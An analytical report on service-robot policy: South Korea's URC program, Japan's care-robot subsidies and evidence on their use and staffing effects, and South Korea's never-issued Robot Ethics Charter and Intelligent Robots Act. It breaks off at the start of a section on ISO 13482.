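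Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of URC, which is surprising for a program of this size. The closest available evidence comes from outside the program and covers the whole industry. *로봇산업의 국내외 동향 및 전망*, a market survey by the bank researcher Kwon (권구복), found that South Korean robot production grew by 19.2% in 2014 but still consisted mainly of factory robots, sold mainly within the country. That is compatible with Oh's judgment, but it cannot show whether URC made the service-robot companies stronger than they would have been without it.

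### Why the national robot failed

Oh attributed the failure largely to the merger. He thought South Korea had lost a chance to lead the world in networked robots and pointed out that Pepper, the robot that Japan's SoftBank later released to great attention, followed exactly the model his team had planned. His explanation of the failure has some merit, because a URC robot depended on servers that somebody had to run. Losing its sponsor therefore did more damage than it would have done to a standalone robot vacuum.

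But the merger came late in the program. Lee and Park's table shows the information ministry's funding ending in 2008, so most of the planned money should already have been spent, even if the ministry hoped for more. The four robots had been finished products since October 2006, and KT was large enough to keep the service going if enough families had wanted to pay for it. Kang and colleagues were already complaining in January 2007 that large companies were not seriously committed to robots. Pepper does little to support Oh's case either, because a robot can attract attention without creating a mass market. By 2024, almost all consumer robots sold worldwide were for household chores.

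Immature technology is a better explanation. The server gave the robots more computing power, but the speech and vision software of 2006 was still not good enough for an ordinary home. Smart speakers, which also combine a cheap device in the room with speech recognition on a server, later sold in large numbers. This suggests that Oh's team was right to rely on the network but did so too early. Smart speakers also cannot move around the home, and their owners do not seem to need them to.

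The most serious problem was that the robots did nothing worth their price. Cho, of the robot industry association, had admitted in 2004 that the industry had no "killer application", a use attractive enough to sell the product on its own, and the pilot did not produce one. Three of the four robots mainly provided information, entertainment, lessons and monitoring, much of which a family could already get from a computer and a mobile phone. The fourth cleaned floors, but Americans could buy a Roomba for about $200, a fifth of the lowest price Oh had announced for the robots in the 2006 trial.

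These two explanations overlap, since better technology would have made the robots more useful, but they have different implications for policy. If the technology was the only obstacle, the ministry needed to fund more research and wait. But if families had no use for a robot that moved around and talked, even perfect speech recognition would not have created a market, and the ministry should have looked for a useful task before choosing a price.

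Oh seems to have moved toward the second view. After URC, he argued that developers must first make clear what a robot is worth to its buyer, then turn it into a product people can buy, and treat it as a continuing service, like a mobile phone.

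## Japan's care robots in nursing homes

Japan's ministries started with an urgent need for care workers, whereas South Korea's information ministry designed a cheap robot and then struggled to find uses for it. According to Vogt and Koenig, Japan needed 1.49 million care workers in fiscal 2012 and expected to need about a million more by 2025. METI and the health ministry paid companies to develop robots that would lift frail older people, watch over them or keep them company, and later helped nursing homes buy the robots.

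### From exhibition to nursing home

METI showed several kinds of robots at the 2005 Aichi exposition, but only the intelligent wheelchairs had much to do with nursing. Between 2005 and 2007, it funded projects that put care staff on the development teams. By March 2009, a METI panel was predicting care robots in Japanese households within five years.

Early products gave little reason for such confidence. Secom sold a robot arm that fed people with a spoon, but at about $4,800 it found few buyers, according to AZoRobotics' *Japan Looks to Robots for Future Aged Care*. Yukihiro Goto, an analyst quoted in the article, thought Japan had not yet produced a commercially successful home robot. Companies were doing better with remote-controlled beds and remote monitoring. Paro, a furry robot seal meant to comfort people with dementia, had sold modestly, with just over 1,000 in Japanese nursing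 homes and hospitals, according to Popular Science's *Some Japanese Patients Shun Robot Helpers*.

In 2012 METI and the health ministry listed priority areas for care robots, such as lifting and communication, and began to subsidize development in them. By 2018 the national government had invested more than $300 million in research and development on care robots, according to Clennett, a recruiter who writes about labor markets.

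The *New Robot Strategy* (2015), a five-year cabinet plan from the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, also covered care. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its goals for care: raising from 60% to 80% the share of people willing to use robots when caring for someone, and using lifting robots to reduce care workers' risk of back pain. The 80% target measured opinion, so the government could have met it without any more robots being used. Back pain was a more practical concern, since 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave it as a reason.

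The strategy was less optimistic than the METI panel of 2009. It acknowledged the view that robots were still far worse than people at handling varied situations and that nobody should expect dramatic improvement in the medium term. It proposed changing society as well as the machines, and called the result a "robot barrier-free society". It also proposed extending the already broad official definition of a robot to include mobile phones and houses.

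Tokyo's Shin-tomi nursing home was for a while the government's showcase for care robots. It used 20 different models, Taipei Times (2018) reported. Residents stroked Paro, the humanoid Pepper led group exercises, and a machine called Tree guided a disabled man's steps while praising him in a gentle voice. Officials hoped other homes would follow, but few probably had the money or staff time to run so many robots.

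### How the subsidies worked

From 2015 the central government gave each prefecture a fund for improving care services, and the prefecture could use some of it to help nursing homes buy robots. According to the terms Eggleston and colleagues collected, a typical scheme in 2017 paid half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000. The prefecture usually decided in advance how many robots it would support that year and funded homes in the order they applied. Some prefectures also limited the number of robots per home. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had a scheme.

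The ¥100,000 ceiling favored cheap devices. It covered half the price of a ¥200,000 bed monitor but less than a fifth of the price of a lifting aid, which cost about ¥570,000 on average in 2025.

Some later schemes were more generous. Chiba Prefecture offers three-quarters of the price, up to ¥1 million per lifting or bathing device and ¥300,000 per device for most others. In an example from its guidance, a 50-bed home buys 20 mobility aids at ¥600,000 each. Three-quarters of the price would be ¥450,000 each, so the ¥300,000 limit applies, and the home gets back ¥6 million of the ¥12 million it spends.

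In fiscal 2024 the government added an ongoing supplement to the insurance fees paid to providers that use technology to improve productivity. The health ministry's survey of late 2025 found that 22.1% of eligible services claimed the supplement's basic rate that August and only 2.7% claimed the higher rate. When the ministry asked providers on the basic rate why they did not claim the higher one, 62% said it would be hard to buy monitors for every resident.

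Among providers with no care technology, 68% told the ministry that the purchase price was a burden and 49% mentioned running costs. But two-thirds had never applied for a subsidy, and about half of those said there was no device they wanted, so a larger subsidy would do little for that group.

### Which robots came into use

The 2009 prediction was about private households, where it failed almost completely. Clennett cites a 2021 study of 444 people who cared for someone at home, of whom only 2% had any experience with a care robot.

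Institutions bought more, although the figures vary with the types of institution surveyed. Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care facilities, about 10% of which had introduced a care robot. Eggleston and colleagues report 17.6% of nursing homes in 2016 and 26% in 2017. Tosaka, Funada and Goto combined three years of a national survey and found robots at 26.7% of 4,688 residential providers. The 10% figure is probably lower because it includes services such as day care and home visits, which have less use for a bed monitor or a hoist. In Tosaka and colleagues' data, providers that already had other digital equipment had about three times the odds of having a robot. Larger providers and those with younger staff were also more likely to have one.

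Recent headline figures are much higher. According to the full report on the 2025 survey, 90.5% of special nursing homes, the main type of long-stay home, had some kind of care technology. Nagasaki Prefecture's *令和6年度介護テクノロジー導入実態調査結果* (2025) found care technology at 75.3% of the facilities that replied, up from 41.3% three years earlier.

Most of that technology is not robotic in the ordinary sense. The national figure includes software for care records and intercoms. Record-keeping software was the most common item among residential services in 2025, at 56.4%. In a press release on the priority areas, the two ministries announced that they would replace the term "robot technology" with "care technology", and they applied the revised list to their programs from fiscal 2025.

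The picture is clearer device by device. The table sets the 2017 figures from Eggleston and colleagues beside the health ministry's for 2025.

| Device | Nursing homes with it, 2017 | Residential services with it, 2025 | Owners who had stopped using it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed sensors and other monitors | 14.9% | 47.2% | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 2.9% | 26.2% | 2.7% |
| Lifting aids | 7.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
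| Communication devices | 2.8% | 2.9% | 18.8% |

The 2025 survey included group homes and short-stay services as well as nursing homes, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Only about 35% of providers replied, and those interested in technology may have been more willing to answer. Different definitions may also explain part of the rise in bathing aids, because the 2017 survey counted special bathtubs, which about 80% of nursing homes already had, as ordinary equipment.

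Still, such problems can't explain so large a gap between monitors and communication devices. Monitors alert staff when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. They cost about ¥250,000 each on average, and 91% of the homes using them did so almost every day. But a bed sensor takes no obvious physical action, so Japan's most successful type of care robot arguably doesn't meet even METI's broad definition of a robot.

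Communication robots were no more common in 2025 than in 2017. One of them, Pepper, is no longer made. In April 2026 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke described in the Taipei Times how staff at a Tokyo home rebooted a Pepper that had been slumped in a corner so that it could lead an exercise class. A human handler stood beside it and did the same movements. Thorbecke also saw plush companions and prototype dolls that use newer AI. These may do better, but they had made no visible difference to the national figures by late 2025.

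### Wright's fieldwork

James Wright, an anthropologist, did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020 for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Wright told Danely in an interview in *Relatives and Robots* that three of those months were spent with engineers at AIST, who were running what was then the world's largest care-robot project, and seven at a care home. The home, which Wright gives the pseudonym Sakura, had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Wright's 2019 article reports that almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability.

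Wright watched how the staff worked before any robots arrived, then followed six-week trials of three machines. Hug lifted people, Paro was there for comfort and conversation, and Pepper led recreation. At the end, the manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough time and did not adopt them.

Staff at Sakura rejected Hug more firmly than either of the other robots, even though they carried out about 400 lifts a day and most of them had back pain. They had to bring the robot to the resident before using it, and it was too big for some of the rooms and corridors. Staff also wanted to care for people with their own hands. One worker said that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, adds that lifting was a time for jokes and gossip, which staff and residents both valued and the robot interrupted.

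All three robots made extra work for staff. In an MIT Technology Review article quoted by Clennett, Wright wrote that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to fetch, charge, operate and clean them, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them during use and put them away. Staff took much of this time from conversation with residents, so the robots took over some of the skilled, social part of the job and left staff with more manual work.

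The staff accepted other technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to do the floors. Wright attributes the difference to the engineers' lack of contact with the people who would use their machines. Allison reports that the AIST laboratory did not ask care workers for their views. METI had put care staff on development teams ten years earlier, so the ministry seems to have forgotten or abandoned a good idea.

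Hundt, a roboticist who admires the book, reasonably objects to its treatment of Paro. A resident called Ito, who had dementia and loved animals, became so attached to the robot seal that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some staff thought this was good for her, while others worried that she was withdrawing from people. Hundt points out that readers learn what the staff felt about this but hardly anything about what Ito felt. Perhaps she found the common rooms noisy and was glad of an excuse to leave. Residents in other care homes have found Paro calming and have used it to make social connections, so a robot that is a nuisance to staff could still be good for a resident.

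Sakura's experience may have been typical. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought robots, along with people from robot companies, and found substantial evidence that use largely stopped within a few months. Still, six weeks may be too short to learn to use a machine well, and homes with wider corridors might have found Hug more useful.

The 2025 survey supports a weaker version of that finding. Almost a fifth of the providers that had bought lifting aids or communication devices no longer used them. Of those with lifting aids, 84% said the aids had reduced the strain on staff. These figures cover only providers that chose to buy, so they would leave out a home like Sakura, which tried a robot and sent it back.

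### Robots and staffing in 857 nursing homes

Eggleston and colleagues studied how robots affect the number of people a nursing home employs, which requires data from more than one home. They used a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes, 223 of which had at least one robot.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The homes with robots were larger, with 48 care workers on average against 40, and were more likely to have a personnel manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. A well-run home might buy robots and also hire easily, without one causing the other. The comparison could also make robots look worse for staffing than they are, if homes bought them because they could not find workers.

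The researchers therefore used the subsidies as what economists call an instrumental variable. A prefecture that planned to support many robots made it easier for its nursing homes to buy them, regardless of the homes' own characteristics. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, then differences in staffing between generous and ungenerous prefectures show the robots' effect.

The researchers estimated that an extra 0.1 planned robots per nursing home raised the share of homes with a robot by about 4.3 percentage points. Their results also imply that the same increase went with about 1.2% more care workers. Dividing 1.2% by 0.043 gives an effect on staffing of roughly 28% for a home that goes from having no robot to having one.

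By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and all staff by about 26%. The whole increase came from workers on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. The number of regular employees fell slightly, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, although the plausible range is about 2 to 50 points.

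These effects are suspiciously large. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about 12 more people, and it is hard to see how a few monitors could add that many. The simple comparison, after adjusting for differences between homes, gave only 4% more care workers. The researchers attribute the gap to homes with hiring problems being more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That may be right, but dividing by 0.043 also multiplies any small difference between prefectures that has nothing to do with robots by more than 20.

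To address this danger, the researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar populations and labor markets, and they adjusted for other local subsidies, such as those for recruiting workers. They could not rule out every difference, because a prefecture that actively promoted robots may also have helped its nursing homes in ways that nobody recorded.

The survey also counted workers, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. Robots had no detectable effect on revenue, and a home with the same income could hardly afford a quarter more labor. Much of the increase therefore probably came from dividing the work among more people. Eggleston and colleagues say that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed.

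The study also did not measure the quality of care. Its conclusion that quality probably did not suffer is an inference from the larger number of nurses and the easier retention. Stanford's announcement of the study, the Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, has a much firmer headline. The announcement also describes a comparison of staffing trends, but the survey draws a new sample every year, so it cannot follow a home over time.

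A separate 2025 study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, which Eggleston and colleagues summarize, provides better evidence on quality. In surveys from 2020 to 2022, residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure sores, and staff restrained them less often. The study adjusted for the homes' size and management but had no equivalent of the subsidy method, so these differences may exist because better homes bought more robots.

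A 2021 lottery for robot subsidies in a metropolitan prefecture offers a cleaner test of how robots affect staffing. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* (2026) compares the 72 facilities that won with the 128 that lost. Adjusting for initial staffing, the winners had about 1.1 fewer care workers than the losers that year, and the gap shrank over the next two years. The winners' share of part-time staff also fell slightly.

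Both results point in the opposite direction from the 2017 study. The lottery covers only one prefecture. It also probably understates the effect on the homes that bought robots, because winning a subsidy is not the same as using a robot. But chance decided who won, so hidden differences between the groups are much less of a worry. Robots most likely changed staffing only a little, and the 28% figure should carry little weight.

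### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Wright found that robots created more work, while Eggleston and colleagues found that robots made it easier to keep staff. Both findings could be right because the studies mostly looked at different machines.

Sakura tried a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a humanoid, but in the 2017 survey monitors were about twice as common as lifting aids and five times as common as communication robots. The subsidy method gives monitors even more weight because it captures only purchases that the subsidy encouraged, and ¥100,000 covers much more of the price of a sensor than of a hoist. Monitors also don't require the fetching and explaining that wore out Sakura's staff. They sit under or beside the bed and can save a worker a walk down the corridor.

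Another difference is that Wright talked to care workers and watched them at work, while the 2017 survey recorded a manager's opinion of whether retention was a problem. Managers tend to be more enthusiastic than workers. In January 2020 Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers, and 72% agreed that monitors relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used monitors, 42% said the devices reduced their psychological burden. The questions were not identical, but the gap is wide enough to suggest some caution about what managers report about their workers.

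Later data only modestly support the retention result. In 2025, 36% of the providers with monitors had bought them partly to help recruit or keep staff, and 22% thought they had helped with this. For lifting aids, the figures were 51% and 29%. Many more providers noticed less strain on their workers, which may help retention in the long run even if managers can't see the connection.

Wright suggested in 2019 that robots might make it easier for homes to employ migrants, by helping with language and with cultural tasks such as leading familiar songs, but that they risked making care work even more insecure and less valued. The statistical study directly tests the idea about hiring. Homes with robots were more likely to have hired foreign workers (21% against 14%), but the effect disappeared when Eggleston and colleagues applied the subsidy method. The simplest explanation is that homes short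 of staff try several remedies at once, though the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

Even the monitors have rarely led providers to cut staff. Of the providers using them in 2025, 40% had switched from fixed night rounds to visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% made fewer rounds, but only 3% had reduced night staff. The government also lets some homes that make advanced use of technology operate with fewer staff than the usual minimum, but the health ministry's data on working conditions included only eight such homes. Official projections still show Japan short by 570,000 care workers in 2040.

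## South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter and the law behind it

In late 2006 the URC pilot put several hundred robots into South Korean homes and kindergartens. The following March, the industry ministry announced the Robot Ethics Charter, a code for people who make and use robots, and promised to finish it that year. Newspapers abroad wrote as if Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were about to become real. The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008 allows the government to issue a charter, but it has never done so.

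### The announcement and the drafting group

The ministry meant the charter to cover the direction of robotics, its ethical limits, the duties of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots, according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007). The Kurzweil Library's *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007), which summarizes a National Geographic report, also lists protection of the data robots collect and a way to identify and trace each machine.

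South Korea's charter was unusual because it would come from a government, but researchers had already done some of the groundwork. In *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안*, a study of robot safety policy, Joo (주일엽, 2011) traces robot ethics to 2002, when the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio proposed an ethics for the people who design, make and use robots. In 2004, a robot conference in Fukuoka issued a declaration that future robots would live alongside people, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a peaceful society.

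Reports differ on who was writing the charter. In March, BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. In May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. A later AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2007) also gave the number as 12, added robot developers to the list, and named Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, as the group's head.

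Twelve is the safer figure for the size of the drafting group, since AFP interviewed Kim. The ministry may have started with five people and added more, but the two lists of occupations hardly overlap and none of the reports mentions a change. Joo's bibliography credits Kim's 2007 paper on the charter to a task force of the university's Robot Industry Policy Forum, so the drafters seem to have worked within an industrial policy forum rather than an ethics body.

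According to Reuters, the ministry planned in May to put the charter online in early June and later print it in elementary school textbooks. By the time AFP interviewed Kim, the target for release was the end of the year again. Joo says the ministry published a draft in 2007. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020), a review of Korean ethics documents, dates the draft to March. That date is hard to reconcile with reports that the task force was still writing in May, unless the March text was an outline.

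### What the draft contained

Joo summarizes the draft's seven chapters, which come to this in English:

| Chapter | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Affirm human-centered ethical rules so that people and robots can live and prosper together |
| 2. Shared principles | People and robots respect the dignity of each other's lives, and the ethics of information and engineering |
| 3. Humans | People always judge and decide in a good way when they make and use robots |
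| 4. Robots | Robots are obedient friends, helpers and partners, and must not injure people |
| 5. Makers | Makers build robots that protect human dignity, and have duties to recycle robots and protect information |
| 6. Users | Users respect robots as friends of humanity and do not illegally modify or misuse them |
| 7. Implementation | National and local governments take effective measures to put the charter into practice |

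Kim described four main concerns to AFP: keeping humans in control, preventing illegal use, protecting data, and making robots identifiable and traceable. Chapter 4 deals with control, chapter 6 with illegal use, and chapters 2 and 5 with data. Joo's summary has nothing on tracing, although the full draft may have covered it. Tracing would have been among the most practical provisions, because an accident investigator or insurer needs to know whose robot caused the damage.

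The rest is very general. Chapter 5 doesn't specify how long a robot may keep recordings made in someone's living room, or who may see them. Nobody could check whether an engineer had decided "in a good way". The draft also treats robots partly as things that makers must recycle (chapter 5) and partly as beings whose lives have a dignity that people must respect (chapter 2).

Hwang and Park sorted the contents of seven Korean ethics documents into 14 topics. The robot draft covers only five: human dignity, the use of data, human control, limits on how the technology may be used, and the division of responsibility. They count the division of responsibility because of chapter 7, which seems generous if that chapter contained only the government's promise to act.

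The draft has no entry under preparing for malfunctions or monitoring products after sale, though these were the more obvious dangers. Joo counts 11 people killed by industrial robots in South Korea from 2002 to 2009, nine of them in manufacturing. In a typical case, a part stuck or slipped out of place, a worker stepped inside the robot's range to fix it, and the arm crushed the worker against a machine or rack. Respect for robots would not have prevented any of these deaths. A charter can reasonably leave such hazards to technical standards, but then people's safety depends mostly on those standards.

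### Asimov's laws

Asimov wrote three laws for the robots in his stories. A robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm, it must obey orders, and it must protect itself. Each law gives way to the ones before it. At first, reporters were careful about linking the charter to these laws. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described the charter as "likely to be modeled" on them, and Reuters also used "likely".

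This caution soon disappeared from the coverage. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), an item in the journal Industrial Robot, told engineers that the government had already drawn up rules for "the robot population" and that these laws "will dictate" how robots behave. The item shares much of its material with the Reuters story. According to the Kurzweil Library's summary, the charter would include ethical standards for programmers to build into the machines.

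Chapter 4 of the draft resembles Asimov's first two laws, since robots must obey people and not injure them. The draft has no version of the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Under chapter 6, users are to look after the robot instead. Joo's summary also shows no order of priority among the rules. Asimov's robots refuse an order to hurt someone because the first law outranks the second, but the Korean draft apparently did not resolve that conflict.

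No company could have programmed such rules into a home robot in 2007. To obey every order or foresee every injury, a robot has to understand speech and recognize its surroundings reliably, and the URC robots could do neither.

The 2008 statute defines the charter as a code of conduct for people involved in developing, making and using robots. It contains none of Asimov's laws and places no duties on robots.

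Korean officials found a sensible use for Asimov's three laws. Joo reports that in 2010 the government's standards agency used them as headings for ordinary design requirements. The first law covered collision avoidance, safe speeds, and shapes without sharp edges or gaps that trap fingers. The second covered easy-to-use controls and an emergency stop that overrides everything else. The third covered a body strong enough to survive a fall and software that keeps out unauthorized users. Engineers can test all of these requirements, and a robot can meet them without understanding them.

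### Objections in 2007

Min Young-gi, a manager at a robot manufacturers' association, did not oppose a charter but told AFP that "the robot industry requires practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". The association had just agreed to supply a nursery school chain with 8,000 networked robots over several years. Companies about to put robots among small children would presumably want to know how heavy and fast a robot could safely be, and what they would owe if one hurt a child. South Korea's first national safety standards for service robots, issued in 2006, already gave them some guidance, but the charter would have added nothing on either point.

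Cheon Joon-suck, a student in a university robot club, told Reuters that ethical restraints imposed before anyone had built advanced robots would slow the technology down. But another student, Kim Jae-jin, thought a charter would reassure people who knew robots mainly from dystopian films.

The government was inconsistent on this. Shim Hak-bong, who ran the ministry's robot team, told Reuters that the charter would "define the technical and ethical limit for developing robots". Kim Dae-won told AFP that the purpose was to find ways for people and robots to coexist, "not to restrict the development of robotics". The draft is much closer to Kim's description. Because it contains hardly anything that would have stopped a research project, Cheon had little to fear, but it would also have done little to prevent dangerous uses.

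Shim also described a commercial motive in Dawn, saying that the charter reflected "our determination to secure the upper hand" in service robots. A country that wrote the first code might look like the industry's natural leader and influence the codes others wrote. The ministry got worldwide publicity from the announcement alone, which may have weakened its reasons to finish the document, though there is no direct evidence that officials thought this way.

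Military robots were to have separate rules because, according to Kim, legal liability could create difficulties for manufacturers. The charter would therefore have excluded the Korean robot most obviously designed to hurt people, a sentry with a machine gun that South Korea had unveiled in 2006 for its border with North Korea.

Hwang and Park find that Korean ethics documents address lethal AI weapons fairly well on paper, but that the country has kept developing such weapons. They suggest this may be because the documents are not compulsory. A simpler explanation for the robot charter is that the head of its drafting group had said military robots were outside the charter's scope.

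### The Intelligent Robots Act

The National Assembly passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, the government promulgated it on March 28, 2008, and it took effect six months later. Article 1 defines the Act's purpose as improving people's lives and the national economy by developing the robot industry and getting robots into use, and does not include safety in that purpose.

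The Act requires the government to write a robot plan every five years and try to fund it. The minister must survey the industry annually. Article 17, the main social provision apart from the charter, requires measures to help disabled, older and poorer people benefit from robots.

Article 2 defines the charter by two aims, to prevent harms "such as destruction of social order" that might come from more capable robots and to ensure that robots improve human life. Destruction of social order is an odd example for a law about vacuum cleaners and teaching robots, and legislators were evidently thinking of far more powerful machines than any Korean company was selling.

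Under Article 18, the most important provision, the government "may enact and promulgate" a charter of ethics for developers, manufacturers and users, but the article sets no deadline. The ministry had announced its charter a year earlier without such a law, so the article mainly confirmed something the government could already do.

Other provisions depend on the charter existing, although the law does not require officials to write it. Each five-year plan must cover putting the charter into practice. Under the second paragraph of Article 18, the government "shall" prepare measures to spread it. Article 41 created the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, the state agency that promotes robots, and made publicizing the charter one of its tasks.

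Two other subjects, robot investment companies and robot theme parks, received far more attention. A robot investment company was a fund that had to put at least half its capital into the robot business. The Act called the theme parks "Robotland", and 11 cities and provinces had bid to host one in 2007. The table compares the Act as it stood in early 2016 with the articles that the industry ministry, now the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025), lists for October 2025.

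| Subject | Articles, 2016 | Articles, 2025 | Heaviest criminal penalty, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics charter | 1 | 1 | None |
| Investment companies | 11 | 0 | Five years in prison or a ₩50 million fine |
| Robot theme parks | 11 | 11 | One year in prison or a ₩10 million fine |

The law's details show the same imbalance as the totals. A theme park developer could compulsorily acquire land for the park's public facilities, receive many other permits through a single approval, and charge for admission. Anyone who called an ordinary business an "intelligent robot investment company" risked a year in prison. Even if the government had issued the charter, a manufacturer that ignored it would have faced no penalty.

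Counting articles somewhat exaggerates the difference. A fund needs detailed rules because it handles other people's money, and so does compulsory purchase because it takes people's property, but a short declaration of principles needs only one article. The absence of any duty or deadline is therefore better evidence of the legislators' priorities than the charter's small share of the text.

The legislators also intended the Act to be temporary. It was due to expire on June 30, 2018, but the National Assembly amended it 18 days earlier, presumably to extend it. Since 2016, legislators have removed the chapter on investment companies and added one on outdoor robots that covers safety certification and compulsory insurance. They wrote these binding rules when robots began to share sidewalks with the public, without waiting for the charter.

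Joo complained in 2011 that the Act and its two supporting regulations concentrated on promoting the industry. Joo found little in them about safety beyond a voluntary quality mark and a plan for a non-binding charter, and wanted new safety clauses or a separate statute. The complaint is persuasive, although some of Joo's evidence is weak. A table of dangers from service robots lists actual drone strikes alongside the fictional killing machines in a *Terminator* film.

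### The enforcement decree

According to Joo, the December 2010 version of the decree implementing the Act required a charter to cover the ethical direction of robot technology and the values and conduct expected of people who develop, make and use robots. These requirements set broad topics but left almost every choice about them to the drafters. The decree did not require a charter to address data, human control or traceability, which Kim had emphasized in 2007.

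The minister had to consult other ministries and robot-related companies and associations before issuing the charter, and then had to publish it without delay. The minister could also consult parents, patients, care workers and others who might live or work beside the robots, but did not have to.

The 2024 version of the decree also provides for a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024). An advisory committee could help write a charter and keep it up to date, but it would not enforce it, because neither the charter nor the Act defines a breach that the committee could punish.

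### Whether the charter was ever issued

The ministry postponed the charter in the year the Act passed. It held South Korea's first workshop on robot ethics in Seoul in 2008. According to Joo, the participants agreed that the government should balance technology with ethics, but they could not settle whether a robot was merely a machine or a new kind of being, whether it could be moral, or how a charter would fit with existing rules. They also wanted to hear from people of different religions, cultures and social classes.

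The participants concluded that expert research and public agreement had to come first, and the ministry decided to write the charter in the medium to long term. People might never agree on whether robots are a new form of life, but the ministry could have told companies how to handle video from a child's bedroom without settling that question. By starting with the hardest philosophical questions, the participants gave the ministry a respectable reason to postpone easier ones like this.

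Work on the charter continued outside legislation. *A Study on the Korean Ethical Guideline of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 2017 paper by Byun (변순용) and three colleagues on why a robot ethics charter was necessary and what it should contain. Researchers proposed a revised version of the charter in 2018.

Some writers have taken such drafts for an official charter. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarizing research by Gal, refers to a Robot Ethics Charter "revised in 2016" and reports that a government agency built its own AI ethics guidelines on it in 2018. The agency may well have used the robot text, but people can revise and build on a draft that the government never adopted, so this is poor evidence that a charter was in force.

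Korean sources, however, show that South Korea has never formally issued a Robot Ethics Charter in any version. Hwang and Park, writing at a public research institute in 2020, list the charter only as a draft from 2007. In October 2025, the Act still contained its article on issuing a charter. The most direct evidence comes from Kim Jun, a team leader at the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, the agency legally responsible for publicizing the charter. At a seminar on November 27, 2026, Kim said that the charter had not got beyond discussion of a draft, according to ZDNet Korea's *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데* (2026).

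This is also a reason to reject a text that circulates online as South Korea's charter of 2012. Its origin is unknown. Hwang and Park list no document from that year, and an official charter from 2012 would contradict Kim Jun's account. Writers should not quote the text as Korean law or policy.

### The case for a voluntary charter

The South Korean government can agree on ethical principles despite the 19-year delay, since it completed a set for AI in August 2026 (정, 2026, *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*). Robot companies also had rules to follow in the meantime. Standards, general product law and, later, the certification of outdoor robots each applied to some of their products. The charter's absence probably made little difference to the safety of any particular machine.

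Companies don't have to follow a voluntary charter, and nobody is responsible for checking whether they do. It gives injured people no right to compensation and regulators no power to take a dangerous robot off the market. It can even do some harm if a government cites the charter as proof that it has dealt with safety. Joo's reading of the Act suggests this was a real danger in South Korea, where the plan for a charter took the place of stronger provisions.

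Legislators have begun to address the questions that need binding rules, introducing five bills on robots and AI-driven machines between June and November 2026. The bills would put three different ministries in charge. They cover accident investigation, insurance and the division of liability, ZDNet Korea reports, although the details are still in dispute. Work has also begun, belatedly, on the practical guidance Min requested. Kim Jun's institute and other bodies have started writing safety guidelines for humanoid robots, according to ETNews' *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수* (2026), as the government prepares to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027.

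Those purchases suggest a way to give a charter some force without a new statute. The government could write the charter's principles into its purchase contracts, so that a supplier that broke them could lose the sale. The principles would have to be much more precise than those of 2007, because a requirement that a robot be a friend is too vague to give a buyer grounds for rejecting it.

Kim Jun made the best case for a charter at the November seminar by describing problems that remain even when a robot is safe and legal. Residents complain about delivery robots that are certified and insured. When an elevator is crowded, nobody knows whether a person or a robot should get in first. Kim wanted education, a charter and public campaigns alongside new laws, because companies were struggling and many people were not ready to accept robots.

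A law about elevators would be excessive, and a technical standard could not settle who ought to give way. People usually work out such customs among themselves, but a short public code could speed this up by giving building managers, delivery companies and residents the same rules to start from. The code would not need penalties, since most people follow rules of courtesy without them. The ministry's 2007 plan to print the charter in elementary school textbooks was a good one for this purpose.

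## What ISO 13482 requires of a personal-care robot

South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter called for robots that would not injure anyone but left engineers to work out how to build them. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), gives engineers a procedure. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong with a particular robot, reduces each danger using measures in a fixed order of preference, and collects evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard contains few numerical limits, so two careful companies could follow it and reach different conclusions.

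*Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body, explains that the standard is needed because the people next to these robots could be old, ill or disabled, and a mistake could seriously injure them.

The English text is 79 pages long, and ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for it. Designers also need the 31 other standards and series that ISO lists as indispensable, which cover subjects from emergency stops to battery chargers.

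### Which robots it covers

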